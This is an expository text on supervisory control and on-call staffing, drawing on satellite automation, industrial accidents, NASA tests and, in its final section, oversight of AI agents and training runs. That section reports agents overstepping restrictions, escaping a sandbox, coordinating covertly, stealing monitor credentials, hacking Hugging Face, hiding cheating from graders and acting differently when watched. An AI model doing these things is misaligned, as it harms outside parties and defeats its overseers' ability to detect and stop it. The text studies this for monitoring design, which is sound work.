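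The result sounds slightly worse than it was. In 18 of the 37 passes, Genie was off or only giving advice, so a person had to do the work regardless of what Genie could do. The 19 fully automatic passes are a fairer test of the software. Even in those, the operators were in the room and may have stepped in when Genie paused, before it could recover. However, they had avoided using Genie in seven passes because they expected it to fail, so the automatic passes were probably easier.

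The group sorted the problems into seven categories and drew a design lesson from each.

| Problem category | What a later system should do |
|---|---|
| Links between the automation and the control system | Keep working under a wider range of conditions |
| Limited capabilities of the automation | The same |
| Anomalies in the automation itself | Let operators inspect and easily change its knowledge and reasoning |
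| Recovery from an operator's error | Help people correct a wrong input |
| Task coordination | Make testing easier |
| Lack of flexibility | Follow standard software engineering practice |
| Limitations of its environment | The same |

Several of these problems would be awkward for an on-call engineer. If an operator types a wrong value at four in the afternoon and the program can't recover from it, the midnight pass fails. The engineer at home then has to work out what a colleague did before leaving, and the satellite may be below the horizon by the time the engineer finds out.

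### Explaining a failure after the pass

The group's next program, AutoPass, did the same job as Genie but followed a model of how operators work. The model allowed for the fact that operators often change the order of their tasks and try another method when something fails. For example, AutoPass compared the number of commands the ground had sent with the number the satellite had received. If the numbers differed, it began the troubleshooting steps that an operator would normally take.

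Eight certified SAMPEX controllers compared the two programs. The experimenters told them they were reviewing recordings of lights-out passes, perhaps from the previous weekend. Each controller watched four automatically controlled passes under the two systems. The experimenter stopped the recording at several points when something unusual happened. The controller then had to describe the situation, explain its cause, say whether the automation was working correctly and, where relevant, suggest a fix.

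The controllers were much more likely to explain what had failed and why, and to suggest a change to the software, with AutoPass than with Genie, where they could hardly ever do so. The comparison is relevant to on-call work because an engineer who arrives after a failure also has only a record of what the automation did. But Mitchell gives no figures for the difference, and the group was testing its own program against someone else's.

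She also says that AutoPass could run a much wider range of passes than Genie without operators present. The eight controllers' answers show that people understood AutoPass's failures better, but they can't confirm this claim. That would require measuring AutoPass's failure rate in a field study like Genie's.

A third program, Apprentice, was meant to collect new rules from on-call operators. When an unfamiliar problem came up, an operator would solve it and add the solution to the program's knowledge, so that nobody would have to solve the same problem twice. The group had not yet tested this when Mitchell wrote her report in 1999. The method also works only if the operator finds the true cause. If an operator restarts a receiver and the signal happens to return, Apprentice may learn to restart the receiver every time the signal drops, which would hide the real fault.

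### Heinrich Hertz

The Heinrich Hertz satellite, launched in July 2023, carries 13 communication experiments, nine technology demonstrations and a military payload. Staff are in its control centre in Bonn only during weekday office hours. University researchers and other users can run experiments at any hour through a website, and software checks that their requests don't conflict.

The designers made human intervention the last resort when a fault occurs. The satellite first tries to solve the problem on board. If it can't, software on the ground can start an automated procedure within 60 seconds. If that isn't enough, the system notifies the people on call. It also notifies them if the software detects an error in the automated procedure.

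The operations team wrote the automatic responses with the satellite manufacturer's support staff and validated them before use. Before a response runs, the planning software checks that it won't conflict with anything else the satellite is doing. Beer and colleagues stress that this approach requires a systematic list of the ways the satellite and ground equipment can fail, with a suitable reaction to each.

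The monitor can also compare readings with each other. It handles satellite and ground readings in the same way, so an operator can write a rule that, for example, raises an alarm if the signal power on the ground doesn't match the signal power in space. This is the same kind of check as comparing the tank's flow meters with its level display. Operators can add such a rule within minutes, without asking a programmer to change the software.

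The satellite can operate on its own for 48 hours, but the control centre is empty for 63 hours every weekend, from 5 p.m. on Friday to 8 a.m. on Monday. If the satellite lost contact with the ground on Friday evening and nobody responded, its 48 hours would run out on Sunday evening. The team could leave most faults until morning on a weekday night, when the centre is empty for only 15 hours, but at weekends it depends on the automatic procedures and the people on call.

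Böcker and colleagues write that while the team was bringing the lights-out mode into service, the system did not behave as expected in several anomalies, and operators corrected it on the next working day. They conclude that a lights-out system needs frequent, quick corrections to remain safe. The delay suggests that these faults were not urgent, or that the satellite's own protection gave the team enough time.

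Heinrich Hertz seems far more successful than Genie, but its task was easier in one respect. The satellite stays above the same point on the Equator, so its ground stations can normally reach it at any time. When Genie failed, the pass could be over before anybody arrived. The two projects also used different standards. Mitchell's group counted every pass that needed help as a failure, whereas calling an engineer is part of the plan at Heinrich Hertz.

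The evidence also differs from that for Genie. Böcker and his co-authors work for CGI, which designed and built the ground system and sells its software. Beer and Moorhouse work for OHB, which leads the satellite's operations, and their co-author Biggins is also from CGI. Neither paper states how many anomalies happened outside office hours, how many the automation resolved, how many calls were false alarms, or how often somebody had to drive to Bonn. The control centre's archive probably contains most of those numbers, and an outside researcher could use them to examine Heinrich Hertz the way Genie was examined.

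## The same faults under the three arrangements

The table below compares the three ways of staffing the water tank. In the lights-out case, nobody is on call and the day shift arrives at eight.

| | Supervisor on site | Engineer on call | Lights-out, nobody on call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the contact | The person, by looking, or the monitor, by sounding an alarm | The monitor | Nobody until the next shift looks |
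| What the person knows on arrival | The night's events so far, if they have followed them | What the message and the displays contain | What the log and the displays contain |
| Delay after an alarm | Minutes | Up to an hour or two | Until the next shift |
| Cost | More than four full-time posts | Day staff, on-call pay and disturbed sleep | Day staff |
| Reliance on the monitor | Partial if the person looks, otherwise complete | Complete between shifts | Complete for any automatic shut-off; no help reaches the tank before morning in any case |
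| What must already be safe | The process, for the minutes before the person acts | The process, until the engineer has driven in | The process, for the whole unattended period |

### Where the time goes

The time from the start of a fault to the end of the response has five parts:

delay = detection + notification + arrival + orientation + action

Detection lasts until the monitor registers the fault or a person notices it. Notification lasts until the person who has to respond knows about it. Arrival is the journey to the controls, orientation is working out what is wrong, and action is fixing it. The order can vary, since an on-call engineer may study the readings before driving in.

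Suppose the supply valve jams at 02:00, just as the factory cuts its draw from 20 litres a second to 12. The water reaches the high-level alarm at 03:23 and the rim at 04:47, 167 minutes after the fault began. The delays below are in minutes and are based on invented response times.

| | On site | On call | Nobody until 08:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 83 | 83 | 83 |
| Notification | 0 | 6 | 277 |
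| Arrival | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Orientation | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Action | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Total | 103 | 154 | 385 |

The first two responses finish before the tank overflows. If nobody comes until eight, about 105,000 litres spill, more than half the tank's capacity.

Being on site removes the journey and the wait for a message, and shortens orientation. On-call duty mainly shortens notification. Detection takes 83 minutes in every column because it relies on the monitor, but a supervisor who compares the flow meters at 03:00 can find the fault 23 minutes before the alarm. An automatic shut-off would remove the three middle terms, but it would need a second valve here because the first has jammed.

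### A silent fault

If the level transmitter sticks at 02:00 instead, no alarm sounds. A supervisor who compares the flows with the level every hour finds the fault by 03:00 and has closed the valve by about 03:20. The on-call engineer gets no message and sleeps through the overflow, so the outcome is no better than with nobody on call.

An on-site supervisor who waits for alarms is hardly better off. At Buncefield, according to the Competent Authority, tanker drivers and members of the public noticed the cloud of petrol vapour and alerted the staff. By the time somebody pressed the fire alarm at 06:01, almost three hours after the gauge had stuck, more than 250,000 litres had escaped.

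Even with earlier detection, the Buncefield supervisors might have struggled to act. Nobody had ever connected the red emergency stop button on their screen, and several supervisors didn't know this. They also had no way to close the pipeline to Tank 912 from their own control room. If the high-level switch failed, they had to telephone another terminal or use an emergency call point on the neighbouring site.

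### A dead monitor

If the tank's alarm program crashes on Friday evening, the tank is unharmed, but any later fault won't trigger an alarm. If faults occur once per 1,000 hours on average, the chance of one before Monday morning is about 6%. An on-site supervisor can still read the displays. An on-call engineer needs a separate device that monitors the program's heartbeat signal and can phone them if it stops. If the device only sounds a horn, nobody will hear it when the control station is empty.

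Staff at a control station can also go a long time without noticing a fault. On 14 August 2003, the alarm program at FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, stalled at 14:14 in a staffed control room. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* describes how the company's computers automatically paged the IT staff as terminals and then servers failed. The IT staff restarted the main server by 15:08, and its diagnostics confirmed that all the expected processes were running. The alarm program was running but still frozen. The IT staff neither told the operators about the failure nor asked them whether alarms were working.

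Chart recorders in the control room had meanwhile begun to draw flat lines, and there is no sign that any operator noticed. Neighbouring companies telephoned about transmission lines that seemed to have failed, but the operators did not understand what the calls meant when taken together. An operator finally told the IT staff about the missing alarms at 15:42. By then three major lines had touched overgrown trees and shut down. Soon after four o'clock the failures began to spread uncontrollably, blacking out parts of the United States and Canada.

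NERC is the council that oversees the reliability of the North American grid. Its report, *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, lists the lack of any system to detect an alarm failure as the first cause. It also notes that scores of routine alarms would normally have printed in the hour and a half before the operators became suspicious. A full test after the restart would have exposed the frozen program at 15:08, when only one of the three lines had failed. Displays that still worked could have shown the operators that failure.

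Alarms at FirstEnergy were so frequent that silence was strong evidence that the alarm system had failed. The tank's monitor, even at its lower threshold, raises an alarm only about once in 48 hours, so a quiet night tells its supervisor almost nothing about whether the monitor is working. The supervisor has to check it with a test alarm.

FirstEnergy in effect had both arrangements at once. The IT staff received automatic calls about the computers, and the operators controlled the grid. Each group had information that the other needed, so the notification delay lasted until someone shared that information.

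### A false alarm

Suppose interference pushes the level reading to 8.3 metres for a few seconds at 02:00. A supervisor on site checks the flow meters and dismisses the alarm within five minutes. The engineer at home takes about 16 minutes to answer and check the readings, then has to get back to sleep. If nobody is on call, the alarm sounds in an empty room and does no harm.

If the designer has connected this alarm to a valve that shuts and stays shut, the consequences are worst in the empty room. The tank holds 120,000 litres at six metres, so a factory drawing 20 litres a second would empty it by 03:40. The supervisor and the on-call engineer have time to reopen the valve before then. With nobody on call, the factory has no water for more than four hours.

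### The longest gap between checks

Silent faults limit how long a station can stay unstaffed. In another invented case, the transmitter's reading sticks at six metres at 02:00 on Saturday, while water enters the tank 0.46 litres a second faster than it leaves. The level rises about eight centimetres an hour and reaches the rim after 48 hours, which is the safe hold time for this fault.

A supervisor who measures the tank with a dipstick every hour finds the fault by 03:00, provided they recognise that an eight-centimetre disagreement with the display matters. If nobody checks at the weekend, the fault goes unnoticed until the day shift arrives at 08:00 on Monday, 54 hours after it began. By then the tank has been overflowing for six hours and has spilled about 10,000 litres.

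The general rule follows from the worst moment for a fault to start, which is just after a check. The fault then goes unnoticed for the whole gap until the next check, and the person still needs time to get to the controls, understand the problem and fix it. So

longest gap between independent checks + time to act < safe hold time

A check is independent only if it does not rely on the failed part. A supervisor who reads "6.0" off the display every hour all weekend has made no independent check. Even the flow meters might not help, because the two flows differ by only about 2%, which may be within the meters' error.

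If acting takes two hours, the gap has to be shorter than 46 hours. The day shift leaves at 17:00 on Friday, so the weekend gap is 63 hours. One visit with a dipstick, at any time between 10:00 on Saturday and 15:00 on Sunday, splits the weekend into two gaps that are both short enough, so the owner doesn't need a supervisor there all weekend.

A person may also look and miss the fault. If each check has an 80% chance of finding it, and the misses are independent, two checks have a 96% chance. Both checks must then fit within the safe hold time, which they would with a visit at noon on each day of the weekend. If the earlier cost formula gives a shorter interval between checks, the owner should use that interval.

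Safety engineers apply a similar rule to equipment. The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for safety systems in the process industries (IEC, 2003) applies it to continuously operating safety equipment that has no backup. The time to detect a fault in that equipment and act on it must be shorter than the time the hazardous event takes to occur. If the action depends on an operator responding to an alarm, the alarm counts as part of the safety system. By the same reasoning, the owner of the tank should treat the paging program and the engineer's telephone as safety equipment.

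Engineers usually want a margin too. *Specifying SIF Response Time* (Dearden, 2022) explains a common rule of thumb that an automatic safety function should respond in less than half the available time. Dearden measures that time from when the reading crosses the trip point, because people may not know when the fault began. For the jammed valve, the available time is 83 minutes, so the limit is about 42. The supervisor's response 20 minutes after the alarm would meet that limit, but the on-call engineer's at 71 minutes would not.

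Dearden calls the 50% figure somewhat arbitrary. It allows the response time to grow by about 7% a year, compounded, for ten years as valves stick and sensors foul. He would instead calculate the margin from the equipment and its duty. An engineer's travel time varies from night to night, so the tank's owner could set the margin from a record of past call-outs. A silent fault has no trip point, so the time has to be measured from the fault itself.

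### Hard cases

The labels "on site" and "on call" are less useful when a person's behaviour doesn't match them. It helps to ask how often the person looks without being called (*attention*), what they can see and operate from where they are (*access*), and how long they take to respond (*delay*).

| Case | Attention | Access | Delay after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person asleep at the control station | None | Full | Minutes, once awake |
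| Remote centre staffed day and night | Continuous, at least on paper | Displays and motorised equipment | Minutes, or a journey if the repair needs hands |
| One supervisor for many plants | Each plant in turn | As above | Minutes, plus any queue |
| Engineers who check from their offices | A few times a day | Displays, but a journey to intervene | Until the next look, unless somebody calls them |

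The sleeping supervisor is an on-call engineer who doesn't have to travel, like a ship's engineer in a cabin near the engine room. When a loud horn sounds, they reach the controls sooner than someone who has to drive in, but a fault that doesn't set off the horn goes unnoticed until they wake up.

A supervisor in a remote centre counts as on site, however far away the process is. In *Automation in Satellite Ground Systems*, Knebel, Bush and colleagues (2005) surveyed civil, military, commercial and European satellite operations. They found that most of the commercial and European tracking stations had little or no operations staff, and concluded that an efficient programme can leave these stations unstaffed and needs no more than one operator per satellite at the control centre.

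It also reports "no evidence that automation increases risk". That is weak reassurance, because the survey measured staff per antenna, per satellite and per pass, not faults. Distance doesn't matter only when the remote supervisor can fix a fault by sending commands. If the tank's valve jams, the supervisor has to send someone, and travel time again adds to the delay.

One person can also watch several processes. An evening operator at the satellite company Inmarsat was responsible for 11 satellites, according to a supplier's product manager quoted in Via Satellite's *Ground Controls*. The arrangement relied on automation, but the company also avoided complicated procedures in the evening, including station-keeping, the manoeuvres that hold a satellite in position.

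A supervisor on duty may have too many tanks to attend to each in time. With 11 water tanks, a five-minute comparison at each would take 55 minutes, so an hourly round would leave almost no time for anything else. If a power failure jammed the supply valves of five tanks at once, the supervisor would have to handle them one at a time. At 20 minutes each, the fourth would be finished after 80 minutes, and the fifth would overflow at 83.

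### NASA's life-support tests

NASA's Johnson Space Center ran two long tests in which the people responsible for a process spent most of their time on other work. *Intelligent Control of Life Support for Space Missions*, by Schreckenghost, Thronesbery and colleagues, describes the control software they built for both tests.

In the 1997 test, four people lived in a sealed habitat for 91 days, breathing oxygen partly supplied by wheat in a separate chamber. The software moved oxygen and carbon dioxide between the chambers and storage tanks. In earlier tests, staff had to be at the console for two eight-hour shifts a day, or 112 hours a week. With the new software, they typically spent six to eight hours a week supervising. Burning solid waste took another six hours each time, or about ten hours a week when the crew did it every four days, which brought the total to under 20 hours a week.

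The rules of the 1997 test allowed engineers to monitor and control the system only from the control room, where the software sounded its alarms. In a later water recycling test with no crew, one engineer each week could check the equipment and software from an office. The engineer checked three or four times a day, including weekends, and went to the laboratory when something needed hands-on attention, such as a network or data problem.

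This differs from ordinary on-call work because the project had no software to notify people who were elsewhere, so engineers usually had to interrupt other work to check on the process. These checks could catch a silent fault, but a fault that the software had recognised might also have to wait for the next check. If an engineer checked at ten at night and again at eight in the morning, the process needed a safe hold time of more than ten hours plus the time to get to the laboratory and act.

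Brief looks also make it harder for people to get oriented, because they miss whatever happened in between. A reading that went wrong and recovered may have left no trace on the current display. Schreckenghost and colleagues found it essential to have software that collected trends, the automation's actions and their effects, and any faults the automation had dealt with. Such a summary would help an on-call engineer for the same reason.

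The water software ran for 98.75% of the year-long test, so it was down for four or five days in total. This is good evidence that the software was reliable, but it doesn't measure how quickly the engineers found faults. Nobody was drinking the water, so faults during the test also had less serious consequences.

The level of automation sometimes changed during the tests without any change in who was watching. Engineers suspended automatic commands while they calibrated a sensor, for example, or while people were inside the plant chamber, where an injection of carbon dioxide could have harmed them. The software kept monitoring during these periods. An engineer back in the office might next check the system four hours later, whether the computer or a colleague was operating the valves.

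A duty roster would list NASA's engineer as off site and the sleeping supervisor as on site. The supervisor would respond sooner to a loud alarm, but the engineer would be more likely to find a stuck transmitter.

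## Supervising AI agents and training runs

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can run commands on a computer, read the results and choose its next step without a person's input. An engineer who starts an agent and turns to other work is in much the same position as the NASA engineer who checked the water recycling software from an office. The companies that build language models also supervise training runs, in which thousands of processors adjust a model for weeks or months.

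### The same four parts

| Part | AI agent | Training run |
|---|---|---|
| Process | The running agent | The run, which changes the model step by step |
| Automated controller | The program around the model, often called a harness, which carries out its commands and returns the results | The training program, and the scheduler that restarts it after a failure |
| Automated monitor | Software or another model that reads the agent's actions | Programs that check the machines and the model's error, and lately a model that reads what the trained model does |
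| Supervisor | The user, or staff who read what the monitor flags | Researchers and on-call engineers |

The process and its controller are harder to separate in an AI agent than in a water tank. An agent chooses each action based on the result of the last one, so it runs a control loop of its own. The supervisor therefore has to judge what the agent is working towards as well as what it has just done. Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act. A monitor can use this as extra evidence, though it isn't independent because it comes from the model being monitored.

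### Approving each action or letting the agent run

Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, asks its user by default before it runs a command or changes a file. On Sheridan's ten-level scale this is level 5, where the computer acts only with approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the drawback "approval fatigue", in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. The user can instead let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong, which is closer to what the tank's supervisor does.

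Anthropic measured in early 2026 how its customers choose between the two. CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reproduces the main findings, and a summary on the website jc-aiwiki adds some figures. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions behind them, approved every action automatically in about 20% of sessions. Among users with at least 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also became more common with experience, rising from 5% to about 9% of turns. (A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop.)

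Experienced users may have become better supervisors, leaving the agent alone until they see a reason to stop it. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* interprets the figures roughly this way. But a user who approves each action can correct the agent by refusing permission, so some of the experienced users' extra interruptions may be the same corrections made a little later. Anthropic also cautions, in text reposted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that users may just be changing the default setting to suit their preferences as they get to know the product. Neither rate measures how many harmful actions each group let through.

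Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest periods an agent worked without interruption grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The median turn lasted 45 seconds, so most users were waiting for the agent rather than monitoring it.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose a scale that names each level after the user's role.

| Level | The user is | What happens |
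|---|---|---|
| 1 | An operator | The user directs the work and the agent helps on request |
| 2 | A collaborator | The user and the agent plan and work together |
| 3 | A consultant | The agent leads and asks for the user's knowledge and preferences |
| 4 | An approver | The agent works alone and asks only about risky or pre-specified steps |
| 5 | An observer | The agent works alone, and the user can read its log and stop it |

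Supervisory control fits level 4 best. A consultant at level 3 can also be a supervisor if they watch the work between questions. Level 5 is borderline, because someone who can only press a stop button can't correct the agent and send it back to work. Feng and colleagues treat the level as the designer's choice, separate from the agent's capability, so the same model could run at level 2 in a hospital and level 5 in a game.

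### Restarting a training run

The supervisors of early large training runs mostly dealt with broken machines. In 2022 Meta published the logbook its staff had kept while training the language model OPT-175B on 992 processors. Hardware failures caused at least 35 manual restarts in two months. Each time, staff paused the run, tested the machines, removed the faulty ones and resumed from the last saved copy of the model, called a checkpoint. They also watched the loss, a measure of the model's error. When it rose sharply, they went back to an earlier checkpoint and made the model learn in smaller steps.

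Two years later Meta described the training of its Llama 3 model on up to 16,000 processors. Over 54 days the run stopped 466 times, about once every three hours, and 419 of the stops were unplanned. Staff had to do significant manual work only three times, and software handled the rest.

Six of the unplanned stops came from silent data corruption, in which a processor returns a wrong answer without reporting an error. That count includes only the cases that a person or an automated check caught. After most failures, the run restarts from a checkpoint and loses a few minutes or hours of work, but a corrupted result that nobody notices can be saved in the checkpoint too.

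By 2026 the model's behaviour during training had become a bigger worry than its hardware. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks, often with tools that let it run code, and receives a reward for success. A run can therefore contain a great many agents, some of which may find unintended ways to earn the reward.

### Watching the whole sequence

OpenAI gave some employees access to a model built to work alone for very long periods, then withdrew it. The company explains in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) that the model sometimes kept trying when it met a restriction, whereas earlier models had stopped and returned to the user. In one case, the user had told it to post its results only to an internal chat, but it also published them on a public website.

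Checking actions one at a time was a poor defence, because each could look acceptable while the sequence led to something no user would have approved. OpenAI therefore added a monitor that reads the whole sequence so far. If the monitor finds signs that the model is getting around a limit, it pauses the session and alerts the user, who can examine the work and resume the session if the alarm was false.

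OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a few earlier situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. The test is encouraging but rough, because OpenAI gives no hit rate or false-alarm rate and the model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour in the replay. OpenAI also made the first version deliberately cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt people less, which involves the same choice of threshold that the tank's engineer faces.

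### From 27 June to 20 July

OpenAI had concentrated this kind of monitoring on internal programming work, and a test of hacking ability exposed the gap in coverage. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit software weaknesses. OpenAI ran it in a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet, with some safeguards off to measure the model's full ability. In July 2026, agents taking the test escaped the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers.

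OpenAI's technical report on the attack gives the following sequence.

| Date | What happened | What staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents left notes for one another in a shared service and reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed some of this |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alarm about activity in the research network | Responders traced it to ExploitGym; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
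| 5 July | Monitoring raised an alarm after the shared service failed | Responders found that agents had gained administrator control, and took the service offline |
| 7 July | | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced an intrusion | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data were affected |
| 19 July | The security tool raised another alarm, at 12:03 UTC | Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37 |
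| 20 July | | OpenAI found evidence that its agents were probably involved, and told Hugging Face |

More than eight days passed between the agents' first access to Hugging Face's internal data and the alarm on 19 July. Another five and a half hours passed before anyone began stopping the tests, and the connection with Hugging Face took another day to establish. Most of the delay was in detection, as with the tank's silent fault.

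The alarm on 27 June was a different sort of failure, because the monitor worked and people correctly found the source but let the run continue. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Stopping the run in June might not have prevented the attack, since the company restarted its tests after a much more serious finding on 5 July.

Information also did not reach the people who needed it, as at FirstEnergy in 2003. In an earlier account of the incident, OpenAI wrote that the leaders of the 5 July response did not know about the agents' message board or understand how important the agents' communication was, although an internal team had seen some of it in May.

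Outside reviewers have checked only part of this history. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The account of the June decision and of the response on 19 and 20 July comes from OpenAI itself.

### Who has to answer now

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) sets out a new procedure. Automated monitors are meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alarms, the system pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the run.

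In June, staff knew where the alarm came from but not how much it mattered, and the run continued. Under the new rule, that uncertainty is a reason to pause the run. Pausing loses computing time, but usually little else if the run has a recent checkpoint.

A month later OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should write a structured safety document before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. OpenAI aspires to have these documents meet the standard of a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument that nuclear and aviation companies prepare. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines include live monitoring, with an alert to a person on call and an automatic pause. They cover training but not the use of finished models.

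IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, adds that a training run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alarm in time. The system thus also checks that the person is responding, as the pedal in a train cab does. Several senior managers should review the safety case, each with a veto. The managers responsible for the run would answer for any incident in their performance reviews, which makes it harder to put all the blame on whoever was on call.

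An incident earlier in September had already tested the August procedure. A model in training reached an outside chatbot service although it was supposed to have no internet access. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitor raised an alarm within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* adds that the run didn't stop automatically as expected, staff were confused about whether it should, and someone ended it by hand two and a half hours after the alarm.

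Detection and notification were fast by the standards of any control room. The delay came from deciding and acting, much as it did at Enbridge, where staff were used to exceeding their ten-minute limit. A written limit seems to have little effect unless a machine enforces it or people practise following it.

OpenAI has since built a faster way to stop research jobs. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a central service that the company announced in November. Every research job has an identity number, and the computers that run the models check with Control Room that the job may continue. Within 35 seconds of a person or a monitor ordering a stop, the job can no longer get output from any model.

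If Control Room itself fails, the computers refuse every request, just as the spring closes the tank's valve when the heartbeat stops. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, this protection already covered research on the most advanced models in November, and other research was to follow within days.

The 35 seconds begin only when the order to stop arrives. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that somebody or something must first detect the problem and decide to intervene. It also notes that OpenAI has published no figures on how often it has used the system or how many false alarms have stopped a job. Stopping a model also leaves its earlier work in place. After the Hugging Face attack, responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

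### Thirty thousand agents

A supervisor can follow one agent on a screen, but a large platform runs many at once. If it ran 30,000, one person who gave each a minute's attention would need 500 hours, or nearly three weeks without sleep, to check them all once. Alarms only partly solve the problem. If each agent causes one false alarm per 1,000 hours, the platform produces 30 an hour, or one every two minutes. EEMUA's guidance for control rooms describes that rate as likely to be too demanding for one operator.

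The usual response is to put more monitors between the agents and the person. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes a system in which simple detectors first look for warning patterns in the model's internal activity, and a second model then reads the agent's recent reasoning and tool use. For the most advanced training runs, OpenAI skips the detectors and starts with the second model. If the second model finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened and can run code to examine the evidence. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing as the work it monitored.

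Suppose the second model wrongly flags 1% of the 30,000 agents each hour, and the investigator dismisses 99% of those flags. People then get three false alarms an hour, which is manageable. But if the model and the investigator each recognise only 90% of real faults, and their errors are independent, only 81% of real faults reach a person. The same arithmetic applies to the tank's monitor and a supervisor who dismisses some true alarms, but here nobody knows what the machines have dismissed.

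OpenAI partly addresses the problem of missed faults by further reviewing a random 5% of the activity that its simple detectors pass as harmless. If the detectors miss 100 faults, the sample should contain about five. That is too few to rely on for catching faults, but enough to estimate how many the detectors miss, provided the further review recognises them.

### Speed

An agent can act faster than a person can read, so an on-call supervisor may be useless against some faults. One action that OpenAI's monitor missed in the July replay was a command to end every process the agent had permission to end on a shared machine. The command happened to time out, but if it had worked, the damage would have been done before any alarm could have reached the supervisor's phone.

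Under the hold-time rule, a designer has to prevent such an action with permissions or a sandbox, because no interval between checks is short enough. Other faults develop much more slowly. When OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face incident through its new monitors, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox and more than 30 hours before the break-in. A team that took its full half hour to decide would still have had more than a day left before the break-in.

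The replay is a favourable test, because OpenAI's engineers built the system already knowing what had happened. It is good evidence that a person on call could have had time to act, but weaker evidence that the monitors would catch a new kind of misconduct.

### Monitors with the same blind spots

When the monitor is a language model, it may share training data and mistakes with the agent it watches, so it may not flag the agent's mistakes. The three alarms at Buncefield had a similar weakness because they all relied on one gauge. A person who reads only the monitor's summary will miss whatever the monitor missed.

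The remedy is again to use readings that fail for different reasons. The alarms of 27 June and 19 July both came from a security tool that watches network and account activity, not from a model reading the agents' reasoning. OpenAI now combines such tools with detectors of internal activity and with models that read transcripts.

Unlike a physical process such as filling a water tank, an AI agent can also interfere with its monitor. On 19 July, agents obtained credentials belonging to the security tool. OpenAI's September guidelines recommend storing transcripts where nobody can alter them, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes training with no live internet access. Such measures limit what an agent can do unnoticed, which makes supervision less important in one respect.

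### Agents that behave differently when watched

Practice faults are less informative when an agent can recognise a test, because it may behave well during the test and badly at other times. Models may also learn to leave incriminating steps out of their written reasoning, particularly if training punishes them for including those steps.

OpenAI found that models in the July incident sometimes tried to erase or alter records to hide their cheating from the automatic grader. It saw little sign of attempts to mislead human reviewers, and none of the concealment attempts it observed changed the logs that graders and monitors rely on. The models were also very open about their intentions in their reasoning, but this is reassuring only if they remain so.

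Under the guidelines, developers should track how often models recognise a test and set limits that block a run. They should also hide the reasoning from automatic graders, so that training doesn't reward a model for making its reasoning look innocent. In its November account, OpenAI says it measures how reliably monitors can detect bad behaviour from reasoning and actions, both during training and before release. These precautions are sensible, but a model may recognise such measurements as tests too.

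### Human oversight in European law

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively in use. High-risk systems include those that select job applicants and those that serve as safety components in the supply of water, gas or electricity. An AI controller for a town's water supply could therefore be covered. OpenAI's internal tests would not be covered, because the Act excludes research and development before a system reaches the market.

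The people who oversee such a system must be able to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or reverse that output
- stop the system in a safe state

The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting, and the organisation that uses it must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 doesn't generally require anyone to be on site. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, it normally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

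These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law has postponed them, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). They now begin on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those used in hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

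Awareness of automation bias is the weakest item on the list, because thoroughly briefed supervisors could still approve every recommendation on the screen. Planting errors, like the wrong diagnoses in Bahner and colleagues' training, would probably help more than a briefing, and a company could keep doing it while the system is in service.
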